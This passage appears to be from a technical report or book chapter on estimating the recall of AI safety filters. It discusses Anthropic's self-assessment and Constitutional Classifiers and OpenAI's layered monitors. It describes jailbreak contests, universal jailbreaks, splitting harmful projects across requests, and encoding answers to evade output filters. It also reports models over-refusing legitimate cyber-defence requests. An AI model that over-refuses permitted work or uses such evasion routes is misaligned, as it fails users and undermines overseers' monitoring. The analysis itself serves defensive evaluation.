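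Late verdicts can also bias the result. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) notes that harmful items may take longer to verify, so leaving out unfinished reviews makes harm look rarer than it is. If ten of the 30 misses in the top band were still awaiting a verdict, the operator would estimate 60 misses and a recall of 94%. The post recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing, because the estimator can't correct this bias.

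*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that uses weighted sampling in production. Every day, it samples individual views of content, favouring content that is risky or widely seen. A language model labels the sample, and the operator monitors the model's accuracy on items with trusted labels. One sample can provide separate estimates by viewers' location, the age of the content and the part of the product where it appeared.

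This system measures prevalence, but the same design could provide the missing number for recall. The operator would have to choose the unit carefully, because a harmful post with a million views counts a million times if the unit is a view and once if the unit is a post. The paper reports its production results mainly in relative terms because the absolute levels for sensitive policies are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to work out how much harm the platform misses.

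### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch carry a mark. An operator can do something similar by running two detectors, A and B, on the same traffic and asking people to confirm the flags.

Suppose A catches 900 harmful messages, B catches 800, and 760 of these are the same messages. A therefore caught 760 of B's 800, or 95%. If B's catches are representative of all harmful messages, A's overall recall is also 95%, and the total number of harmful messages is 900 ÷ 0.95, or about 947. In general,

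estimated total = A's catches × B's catches ÷ catches in common

The method takes little labor because nobody has to read unflagged messages. But it assumes that the detectors miss harmful messages independently, which two filters trained on similar data are unlikely to do. If there are actually 1,200 harmful messages, then A's recall is 75% and both detectors missed 260 of them.

The operator can't detect the error from the counts. Together the detectors found 940 different harmful messages, and any total of 940 or more fits these counts. A's recall is therefore at most 900 ÷ 940, or 95.7%, so the estimate of 95% is close to the best possible case.

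These numbers could come from 900 plain requests and 300 disguised ones. B catches 800 of the plain requests and none of the disguised ones. A catches 855 of the plain requests (95%) and 45 of the disguised ones (15%). If the detectors' mistakes on plain requests are independent, A also catches 95% of B's 800, an overlap of 760. The 95% estimate is A's recall on plain requests, because B catches only those.

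The operator can reduce the problem by estimating each input group separately. For plain requests, the formula gives 855 × 800 ÷ 760 = 900, which is the correct total. For disguised requests, the detectors have no catches in common, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate. The operator can at least tell from this that they can't use B to judge A's recall on disguised requests.

A better choice for B is a source that works differently from A, such as user reports or investigations of whole accounts. But if A and B mostly catch different kinds of harm, they will catch few of the same messages, and the formula will overestimate the total and underestimate recall. Skipping the human check can cause the same error, because false alarms from only one detector are counted as harmful messages that the other missed.

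### Comparison with a stronger detector

Many operators have a more accurate detector that is too slow or expensive to run on every message. They can run it on a sample of traffic and calculate relative recall, the share of items flagged by this reference detector that the guardrail also flags. The arithmetic is the same as for A's 760 out of B's 800, but the operator doesn't have to claim that the reference detector catches all harm.

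In October 2026, Anthropic published a study with recall figures for a system named self-assessment. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes how it works. After Claude replies, the system prompts it to write a short assessment of the conversation's safety, which can include the type of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused the request. Users don't see the assessment. The system passes flagged conversations on for further investigation but doesn't block anything. It has been running on a large share of Claude's traffic since June.

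On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more resource-intensive classifier had flagged. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, and the false-positive rate was 1%. Anthropic acknowledges that the system can miss harm, especially when people try to get round its safeguards.

The main advantage is lower computing cost. According to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in Bengali, each check uses about ten extra tokens (word fragments a model processes) and adds less than 2% to computing costs, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard. A cheaper check that finds most of what an expensive one would may well be the better choice if it can run on far more traffic.

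The same report describes the 78% as the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment found, without mentioning the other classifier. That turns relative recall into recall, and the two can be far apart. Suppose the reference catches 80% of all harm and all its flags are correct. If the guardrail catches 78% of those items, it catches 0.78 × 0.80, or 62.4%, of all harm. It may also catch some of the remaining 20%. If it catches none of that, its true recall is 62.4%, and if it catches all of it, true recall is 82.4%. With c for the reference's recall and ρ for relative recall, the bounds are

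cρ ≤ true recall ≤ cρ + (1 − c)

The next table applies them to both of Anthropic's figures. The values for the reference's recall are hypothetical.

| Reference's recall | True recall if relative recall is 78% | True recall if relative recall is 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74.1% to 79.1% | 89.3% to 94.3% |
| 80% | 62.4% to 82.4% | 75.2% to 95.2% |
| 50% | 39% to 89% | 47% to 97% |

The upper bounds are unrealistic because the weaker detector would have to catch everything the stronger one missed. True recall is more likely to be below 78% than above it, since the weaker detector will often miss the same conversations as the stronger one. If self-assessment caught 40% of the conversations the stronger detector missed, its true recall would be about 70%, assuming a reference with 80% recall.

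These bounds no longer hold if the reference flags harmless conversations. Suppose it flags 1,000 conversations, of which 900 are harmful, and the guardrail flags 780 of the 1,000. Between 680 and 780 of those are harmful, so the guardrail's recall on the 900 is between 76% and 87%. Its relative recall is lower when it correctly leaves the reference's false alarms unflagged. The false-positive rate is also distorted if the operator treats the reference's verdicts as the truth, because harmful conversations that only the guardrail flagged then count as false alarms.

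Prothom Alo also reports a test in which researchers removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data. Claude still flagged 90% of these threats, which suggests that self-assessment isn't limited to the kinds of harm it was trained on. This doesn't show that self-assessment works better on unfamiliar threats than on ordinary ones, because the 90% and the 78% were measured on different sets of items.

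In August, self-assessment also flagged more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse that were linked to a single customer. One such account can dominate recall measured on live traffic. If a guardrail catches all 100,000 of one customer's incidents and half of 1,000 incidents from everyone else, its recall per incident is 99.5%. Also reporting recall per account would reveal the difference between that customer and the rest.

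A reference detector can also examine old traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic did this after discovering the gap in its filter coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every human message from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

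That is good evidence about the transcripts that staff read. How far it applies to the other chats depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which can't be calculated from its flags. Many of the red-teaming transcripts presumably contain requests that Sonnet 5 should have flagged, so the share of those requests that it flagged would give a rough idea of its recall, at least for misuse that resembles red-teaming.

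An operator with a reference detector can also use its scores to choose which unflagged messages people read. A disguised request that ranks near the bottom by the guardrail's scores may rank near the top by the reference detector's, so reviewers would be more likely to find it. Their labels would provide some evidence about harm that neither detector flagged.

### OpenAI's image classifier

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A model card describes a model's design, intended uses and performance. Almost no performance figures of this kind had been public before. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had called it an open secret, in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, that no one could say how well child-safety algorithms work.

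OpenAI evaluated the classifier online, on images from its products, and offline, on stored images with known labels, which allow recall to be calculated. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and say it should investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. Other developers don't publish comparable figures, so readers can't tell whether their classifiers do better.

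The offline data came from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation that receives reports of such material. Someone had already found these images, so the data probably underrepresents images that existing methods tend to miss. Offline recall may therefore overstate how much the classifier would find in live traffic.

El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers in the online evaluation confirmed 72% of the classifier's flags as new abuse material. "New" matters because platforms can already recognise known images by matching their digital fingerprints. The 72% measures precision, so it doesn't help to estimate how many new abuse images the classifier missed.

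OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing system. Business Standard reports that the new classifier could cut the images sent for review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones, and that its flags were about twice as likely to be correct. These figures are consistent, because if 52 flags yield as many abusive images as 100 did before, precision rises by a factor of 100 ÷ 52, or 1.92.

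UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* instead reports that the classifier makes 48% fewer *false* flags. That can't be right if the new classifier's precision in the comparison was 72%. For every 72 correct flags, the new classifier would make 28 false ones and the old system about 54. The old system's precision would then be 57%, making the new classifier's flags only about 1.3 times as likely to be correct. A 48% reduction in all flags is more plausible.

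Halving the workload is a major improvement for reviewers, who have to look at these images. But finding "about the same number" as the existing system doesn't establish recall on live traffic, because the existing system's recall is unknown. Both systems might find about 90% of new abuse images, or only about 40%.

Two systems can find the same number of images but not the same images. Suppose each finds 720. If 700 are the same, the estimated recall from capture and recapture is 97%, though the true figure would be lower if both systems overlook the same kinds of image. If only 400 are the same, the estimate is 56%, and running both systems together would find 1,040 images instead of 720. Publishing the overlap would therefore help other organisations decide whether to replace an existing detector with this one or add it alongside. A labelled sample of images that neither system flagged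 would be more informative, but people would have to look through a very large number of private pictures, nearly all of them harmless.

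## What several filters catch together

Large AI products usually run more than one filter. The filters' combined recall depends on the recall of each filter, how the operator connects them, and how often they miss the same items.

### When any filter can block

Suppose two filters check every item, each with a recall of 90%, and a flag from either one blocks the item. If their misses are independent, the second filter catches 90% of what the first missed, so their combined recall is 99%. If they miss exactly the same items, combined recall stays at 90%.

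With r₁ and r₂ for the two recalls, independent misses give

combined recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

A formula that doesn't assume independence uses s, the share of the first filter's misses that the second one catches:

combined recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁)s

The second filter's recall on items the first one misses (s) is usually lower than its overall recall (r₂), because an item that gets past one filter is often hard for the other too. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are disguised, and each filter catches 99% of the plain ones and 9% of the disguised ones. Each filter's overall recall is then 90%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the two filters together catch only 91.7%, because most disguised requests get past both. In this example s is about 17%, compared with an r₂ of 90%.

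A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter has a false-positive rate of 1%, the pair has a rate between 1% and 2%, so a fair comparison sets the pair and a single filter to the same total rate. In the two-curve model, one filter with a 1% false-positive rate catches 75% of harmful messages, and a filter set to 0.5% catches 66%. Two filters set to 0.5% have a combined false-positive rate of about 1% and catch 89% if all their errors are independent. If they miss the same harmful messages but raise different false alarms, the pair catches only 66% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75% for the single filter.

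### When one filter screens for another

To save time and money, many operators run a cheap filter first and send only what it flags to a stronger one, an arrangement that engineers call a cascade. The system blocks an item only if both stages flag it, so

combined recall = r₁ × (recall of the second stage on the harmful items it receives)

If the first stage sends 95% of harmful items to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall. Even a perfect second stage can't raise the system's recall above 95%.

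The second stage has to be tested on the items the first stage passes to it. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful items and the second catches 90% of *all* harmful items in a separate test, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 85%, if the second stage would have caught everything the first drops, to 90%, if it would have missed all of it. Overlapping misses therefore raise a cascade's recall, although they lower recall when any one filter can block an item.

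A filter's recall must also be multiplied by the share of harm that is in the traffic it examines. A filter with 95% recall that examines 80% of traffic catches 76% of all harm if harm is equally common in examined and unexamined traffic. If half of all harm is in the unexamined 20%, the filter catches only 47.5%. Operators usually know what share of traffic they examine but not what share of the harm it contains, and attackers who find an unexamined route have a strong incentive to use it.

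### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a cascade of filters meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. A fast topical classifier first checks whether content relates to biology. If it does, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat, if any, an answer falls into and whether the user may see it. The cascade checks user messages, calls to external tools and final answers in all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning model and its "mini" version. The card reprints test results from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) because the two products use the same monitoring models.

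| Stage | What the test asked it to distinguish | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The cascade's recall on harmful requests can't be found by multiplying the two filters' recalls, which gives 80.4%, because they were measured on different sets of conversations. The topical classifier's 96.0% is the share of biology conversations it recognised, and most of those are harmless. Its recall on the harmful ones could be higher if they contain obvious vocabulary, or lower if users disguise the subject. The monitor's 83.8% comes from a deliberately hard test that included borderline cases and items an earlier version had missed, so its recall on ordinary harmful requests is probably higher. A valid calculation would take one set of harmful conversations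 and find the share that the topical classifier passes on and the monitor then catches.

The GPT-5 card also reports how the monitor handled attacks that had beaten the model's own safety training. In a contest on Gray Swan's platform, participants submitted 277 jailbreak reports from 28,367 attempts. The reports fell into six types. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors, so the monitor missed none of the real jailbreaks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate for such attacks if the examples are independent. If all examples of a type turn out alike, only six results count and the upper bound is 39%.

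The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, got further. OpenAI had given it details of the monitor's design and reasoning, and it found several jailbreaks that beat the model but not the monitor, and one that beat every layer. OpenAI was patching that one when it published the card.

### The safeguards around GPT-5.6

By July 2026, OpenAI had extended this design to cybersecurity and added further layers. One layer is the GPT-5.6 models' own safety training. For higher-risk cases, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers on two of the three models, Sol and Terra, to monitor the model's internal calculations as it writes. If the classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text until a separate check decides whether to block the answer.

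All three models also have a two-stage monitor. The first stage is an updated version of the older topical classifiers plus, for Sol and Terra, new activation-based ones. If any classifier flags content, a "safety reasoner" similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides whether to block it. The monitor therefore uses both arrangements, since one classifier is enough to escalate content but blocking it also requires a decision by the reasoner.

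The card's introduction says the system scans "certain conversations", but its detailed description says the two-stage monitor applies to all conversations. Probably every conversation goes through the topical classifiers and only some reach the reasoner.

OpenAI tested the whole monitor on difficult cases, some synthetic and some from real traffic and investigations. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

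| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Recall on generated answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Combined recall if misses were independent | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| Reported overall recall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

In cybersecurity, overall recall is less than one percentage point higher than recall on answers alone. If the figures all describe the same conversations, and a flag on either the prompt or the answer counts as a catch, then the answer check caught only about 23% of the cybersecurity conversations that the prompt check missed, and about 58% of the biology ones. These percentages are tentative because OpenAI doesn't say whether the figures describe the same conversations. But a large overlap in what the two checks catch would be unsurprising, since the same monitor performs both.

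OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, using the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% using that jailbreak at first, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% applies to this attack only. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. It had far more access than an ordinary attacker, including the safety reasoner's chain of thought and live feedback on the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

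### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-known layered defence consists of an input filter and an output filter, either of which can block an exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on machine-written examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the system should allow and block. The output filter updates its score with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

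Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, and 4.4% succeeded when the filters were added. The filters increased compute use by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they led to about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that wasn't statistically significant.

The 86% and 4.4% are attack success rates, not filter miss rates, because they also depend on Claude's own refusals. Without filters, 14% of the attacks failed. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 94.9% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, assuming Claude would have given similar answers in both runs. That figure is close to the 95.6% of all attacks that failed against the whole system only because Claude stopped so few by itself.

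Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of human red-teaming prompts. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The input filter therefore stopped about 86% of the attacks that got past safety training, and the output filter stopped about 75% of those that remained. These percentages are based on the attacks that the previous layer missed, so they don't assume that the layers fail independently. However, they come from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and high recall is much easier to reach at such a high refusal rate.

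A group of 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak the same prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the jailbreaks in the 113 reports drew answers to all ten, even when an answer counted if it had half the detail of an unprotected model's. Nine drew answers to more than six by that standard. One had seemed to succeed, but only because a software error sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer, so even a filter with perfect recall can let harm through if the system stops the output too late.

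Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter criterion because a non-expert would need reliable help with most steps of a long process. That criterion is reasonable for weapons development but would be a poor one for harms that need only one answer.

The filters were less successful in a seven-day public demonstration in February 2025, which posed eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, all in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours trying. They had advantages that real attackers would lack, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed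 enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

### What the 2026 successor changed

Further testing found that the two filters shared a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a request across harmless-looking text, and others that disguise the answer so that it makes sense only alongside the request. The input filter checked only the request and the output filter checked only the answer, so neither examined the two together.

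The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange" filter that reads the answer together with the request. This raised compute use by half, so they put a smaller filter in front of it, which used about a third as much compute and sent roughly 10% of traffic on to the exchange filter. The final version replaces this first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude produces anyway and so needs almost no extra compute. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external filter, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked.

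Red-teamers attacked each version. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
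| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two external filters in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were as vulnerable as the original, they would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests. These rates measure how often attackers found a broadly effective attack, so they aren't recall figures either.

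Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop can't come from the new architecture.

No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the earlier cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

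### Do layers make up for weak filters?

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Two filters with 80% recall would together catch 96% of attacks if their misses were independent, and three would catch 99.2%. On this view, several mediocre filters can together catch as many attacks as one excellent filter that nobody knows how to build.

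Layers can also make an attack less useful, because an attacker who has to get past several checks may need so much disguise that the model's answers get worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on hard science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This benefit isn't guaranteed, since OpenAI's best automated jailbreak barely reduced Sol's score.

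The main objection is that filters built by one company often learn from similar data and apply the same definition of harm. If the constitution behind Anthropic's filters leaves out a type of harm, every filter trained on it may miss it. Filters from different developers can share weaknesses too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard, GuardReasoner, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard all missed nearly every adaptive multi-turn attack. Combined recall can't exceed the sum of the individual recalls, so all four together would have caught at most 6% of these attacks.

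OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but it doesn't report how well this works. Cunningham and colleagues provide some direct evidence that filters trained on similar data aren't necessarily redundant. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with those of an external filter than the scores of two external filters did with each other, although all three had learned from similar data. Pairing the probe with an external filter also reduced successful attacks more than pairing the two external filters. This is probably because the probe reads the model's activations, while the external filters read text. However, a lower correlation across all scores doesn't prove that the filters rarely miss the same attacks.

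The evidence supports adding layers that use different information, but not estimating their combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates. The exchange filter helped by reading two things together that the older filters had read separately. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, a second check of similar text by the same monitor seems to have added little. An operator can measure how much a new layer adds by testing it on attacks that got past the existing layers, then repeating the test after attackers have had time to adapt to the new and existing layers.

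### Account bans and human review

A ban can stop a user before they get enough harmful answers to do serious damage, though it can't retract the answers they already have. OpenAI expects biological misuse to take weeks or months of persistent effort, which gives its staff time to notice. When a GPT-5.6 account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI can review the account automatically or by hand, then apply stricter filters, restrict access to sensitive capabilities or ban the account.

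Human reviewers mostly see what automated systems escalate, so human review is the last stage of a cascade. If the automated systems escalate 60% of harmful accounts and reviewers recognise 95% of those, the operator acts on 57% of all harmful accounts. Reviewers can't correct a blind spot that all the filters share. But because they can clear innocent users, the operator can lower the threshold for escalation without banning more people by mistake, which can raise recall.

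Enforcement works best against people who develop an attack on the product itself, because their repeated attempts leave a record. In the Gray Swan contest, the system blocked participants about once every four messages. OpenAI says that developing the jailbreak that beat all of GPT-5's layers would in practice have triggered many flags and eventually led to a ban. However, someone who copies a finished jailbreak may not trigger any flags.

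Bans are also harder to target when people reach a model through another company's app. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each end user, so it can block one person without cutting off the whole app. For GPT-5.6 these identifiers are optional, and without them OpenAI may be unable to tell which of an app's users is triggering the alarms.

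## Why no filter catches everything

A filter that blocks every message has a recall of 100%, but it makes the product behind it unusable. The claim that no filter catches everything therefore applies only to filters that let useful work through.

A filter that reads only the text cannot separate a harmful request from a harmless one when their text is identical. Filters also miss harm because they examine only part of what a user does, or because they learned from a limited set of examples, but an operator can reduce those misses with more context or more data. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, so there is no fixed set of items to catch.

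### Identical text from attackers and defenders

A security analyst who finds malware on a company's server may ask how the malware survives a restart, and someone writing malware may ask the same question word for word. A filter that reads only the question has to treat both people alike, so it either blocks the analyst or misses the attacker. Flagging the question at random doesn't help, because recall on identical text always equals the false-positive rate. A filter that flags the question 30% of the time, for example, catches 30% of the attackers and blocks 30% of the analysts.

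Suppose a share d of harmful requests has the same wording as harmless ones, and the filter flags a share g of the requests with those wordings. Even if it catches every other harmful request,

overall recall ≤ (1 − d) + d·g

With d at 10%, a filter that flags none of the shared wordings can't exceed 90%. To reach 95% it has to block half of the legitimate users who write them, and to reach 99% it has to block nine in ten. (This assumes that attackers and legitimate users choose among the shared wordings in the same proportions.)

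This limit is stricter than the overlap in the two-curve model, because a better filter can reduce that overlap but can't separate two copies of the same text. The value of d is probably tiny for threats against a named person and much larger in cybersecurity, where defenders study the attackers' tools.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI measured how often language models refuse to help defenders. They used 2,390 requests, all from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests with attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. By task, it ranged from zero for log analysis to 34.3%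 for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to break into).

The 12.2% counts refusals by the models themselves, not flags from a guardrail. No attackers took part in the test, so it can't measure recall. It is closer to a false-positive rate for models from 2024. The count also includes vague answers and polite deflections, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale's website, describes them all as outright refusals.

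Campbell calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data, but the published rates imply that about 118 of the requests contained attack vocabulary and that these account for only about 36 of the 291 refusals. When the researchers tried to predict refusals, attack terms and claims of authorization together scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models apparently refused requests whose meaning was close to that of harmful ones, so avoiding a few alarming words wouldn't have solved the defenders' problem.

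The models refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders said they had authorization, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a claim. Removing the claims lowered the refusal rate for the same tasks to 13.7%. The highest rate in the study was 50%, for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization, but this figure seems to come from only ten requests, and its 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%.

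A model can reasonably give little weight to a claim of authorization in a prompt, because an attacker can easily copy it. Campbell recommends that products take authorization from the system instead of from the prompt text. An operator could, for example, verify security professionals and loosen the filter for their accounts. This avoids the limit of a filter that relies on text alone, though an attacker could still steal a verified account.

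Another option is to judge the answer instead of the user's intent. OpenAI argues in its GPT-5 system card that a choice between answering and refusing suits biology and cybersecurity poorly, because a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. It trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it safely can be. This should spare many defenders a refusal, but it doesn't help those who need exactly the details an attacker needs.

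### Disagreement about what is harmful

Experts can disagree about which requests are harmful. Suppose two expert reviewers read the same requests. Both consider 940 of them harmful, the first reviewer adds 30 more, and the second adds a different 30. A filter that matches the first reviewer's judgment perfectly has a recall of 100% by that reviewer's labels and 940 ÷ 970, or 96.9%, by the second's. To reach 100% by both sets of labels, it would have to flag all 1,000 requests that either reviewer considers harmful, and each reviewer would then count 30 false alarms.

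Both reviewers apply their own standards correctly, so a more careful labeller can't resolve their disagreement the way they could correct a labelling error in a test set. A written policy narrows the disagreement, but words such as "detailed" or "credible" still need interpretation. If a filter's recall is already about 97% on such items, the remaining 3% may depend on who does the labelling, in which case no engineering can remove it.

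In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that classifiers catch all harmful text. A proof needs an exact definition of harm, but they note that harmful behaviour has no natural one, so they used 10,000 examples of toxic text as the definition. Every test set similarly uses examples to define harm, usually implicitly.

In the Scale study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the defenders' requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The three developers may have disagreed about what to refuse, but the models may also have differed in how well they recognised defensive work, so the gap doesn't measure disagreement alone.

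### Harm spread over harmless requests

A user can split a harmful project into requests that are each harmless. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be benign, so a user could request them in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that reads one conversation at a time could judge every request correctly and still fail to stop the project. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt, and they credit a similar idea to an Isaac Asimov novel in which robots that may not harm people each perform an innocent task, and together the tasks poison someone.

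Suppose a harmful program has three parts. Each month, 20,000 users request at least one of them for ordinary reasons, and ten users request all three to build the program. Blocking all three parts would stop the ten but also block the 20,000 legitimate users. A filter that can link requests by account can instead flag just the accounts that request all three, perhaps 50 in total. But if four of the ten attackers split their requests across several accounts or several companies' products, the filter catches only the other six, so its recall per project is 60%. An operator can raise recall by linking more accounts, which reduces users' privacy, but it can't examine conversations with a competitor's model.

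An attacker who splits a project into parts has to know which parts to request and how to put them together, although the model may sometimes supply that knowledge too. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model that prints single letters doesn't help someone who wants a forbidden text, because the user would already need to know the text to put the letters in order. Splitting a project therefore helps people with some expertise more than it helps the novices whom many safeguards are meant to stop.

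### More wordings than examples

A filter learns from a finite set of examples, but people can phrase a request in a practically unlimited number of ways. If each of 20 words in a request has three interchangeable options, the request has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. The filter learns patterns that carry over to new wordings, but nobody can check that those patterns hold for all 3.5 billion.

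Filters fail most often on unfamiliar types of attack. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes small trained classifiers as fast and cheap but tied to their training data, so a new policy or family of attacks requires new labels and retraining. This is the least fundamental of the reasons, because the experiments with weekly updates showed that retraining works. Filters still miss some new attacks until the next update.

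Kezins and colleagues looked for such gaps by calculation instead of by trying attacks. They trained three toxicity classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Just before such a classifier gives its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers drew boxes around the points for their 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. For all three classifiers, every arrangement of boxes contained points that the classifier would let through, even at a threshold low enough to catch every toxic text in the evaluation set.

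That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the lowest-scoring point combines the worst value in every dimension at once, and there may be no text that produces it. The researchers can't turn the points back into text to check. Some boxes also contained harmless texts, which a classifier should pass. In a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, the single box for GPT-2 had a precision of only 56%.

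A second version of the test replaced the boxes with bell curves, which give little weight to remote corners. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the certified figure was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at the lower threshold. The work shows that perfect recall on a test set doesn't prove perfect recall on all similar inputs, but it doesn't establish that an attacker could find a wording that gets through.

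### What the impossibility results prove

Glukhov and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments that filters can't reliably classify text by its meaning. One applies Rice's theorem to filters that classify programs by what they do. If a policy permits some behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it complies. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. They cite virus detection as a sign that the problem is difficult in practice too.

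Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is always right about both harmful and harmless programs. A cautious filter could still catch every harmful program by passing only those it can verify as harmless and blocking all others. It would also block the harmless programs it couldn't verify, so the theorem implies a trade-off between recall and false positives.

The other argument concerns filters that read only the model's answer. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, that the user can decode it, and that a harmful answer remains harmful when encoded. A filter that doesn't know the code can never rule out that an innocent-looking answer is an encoded harmful one. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such a filter can be consistent only if it blocks every answer or allows every answer.

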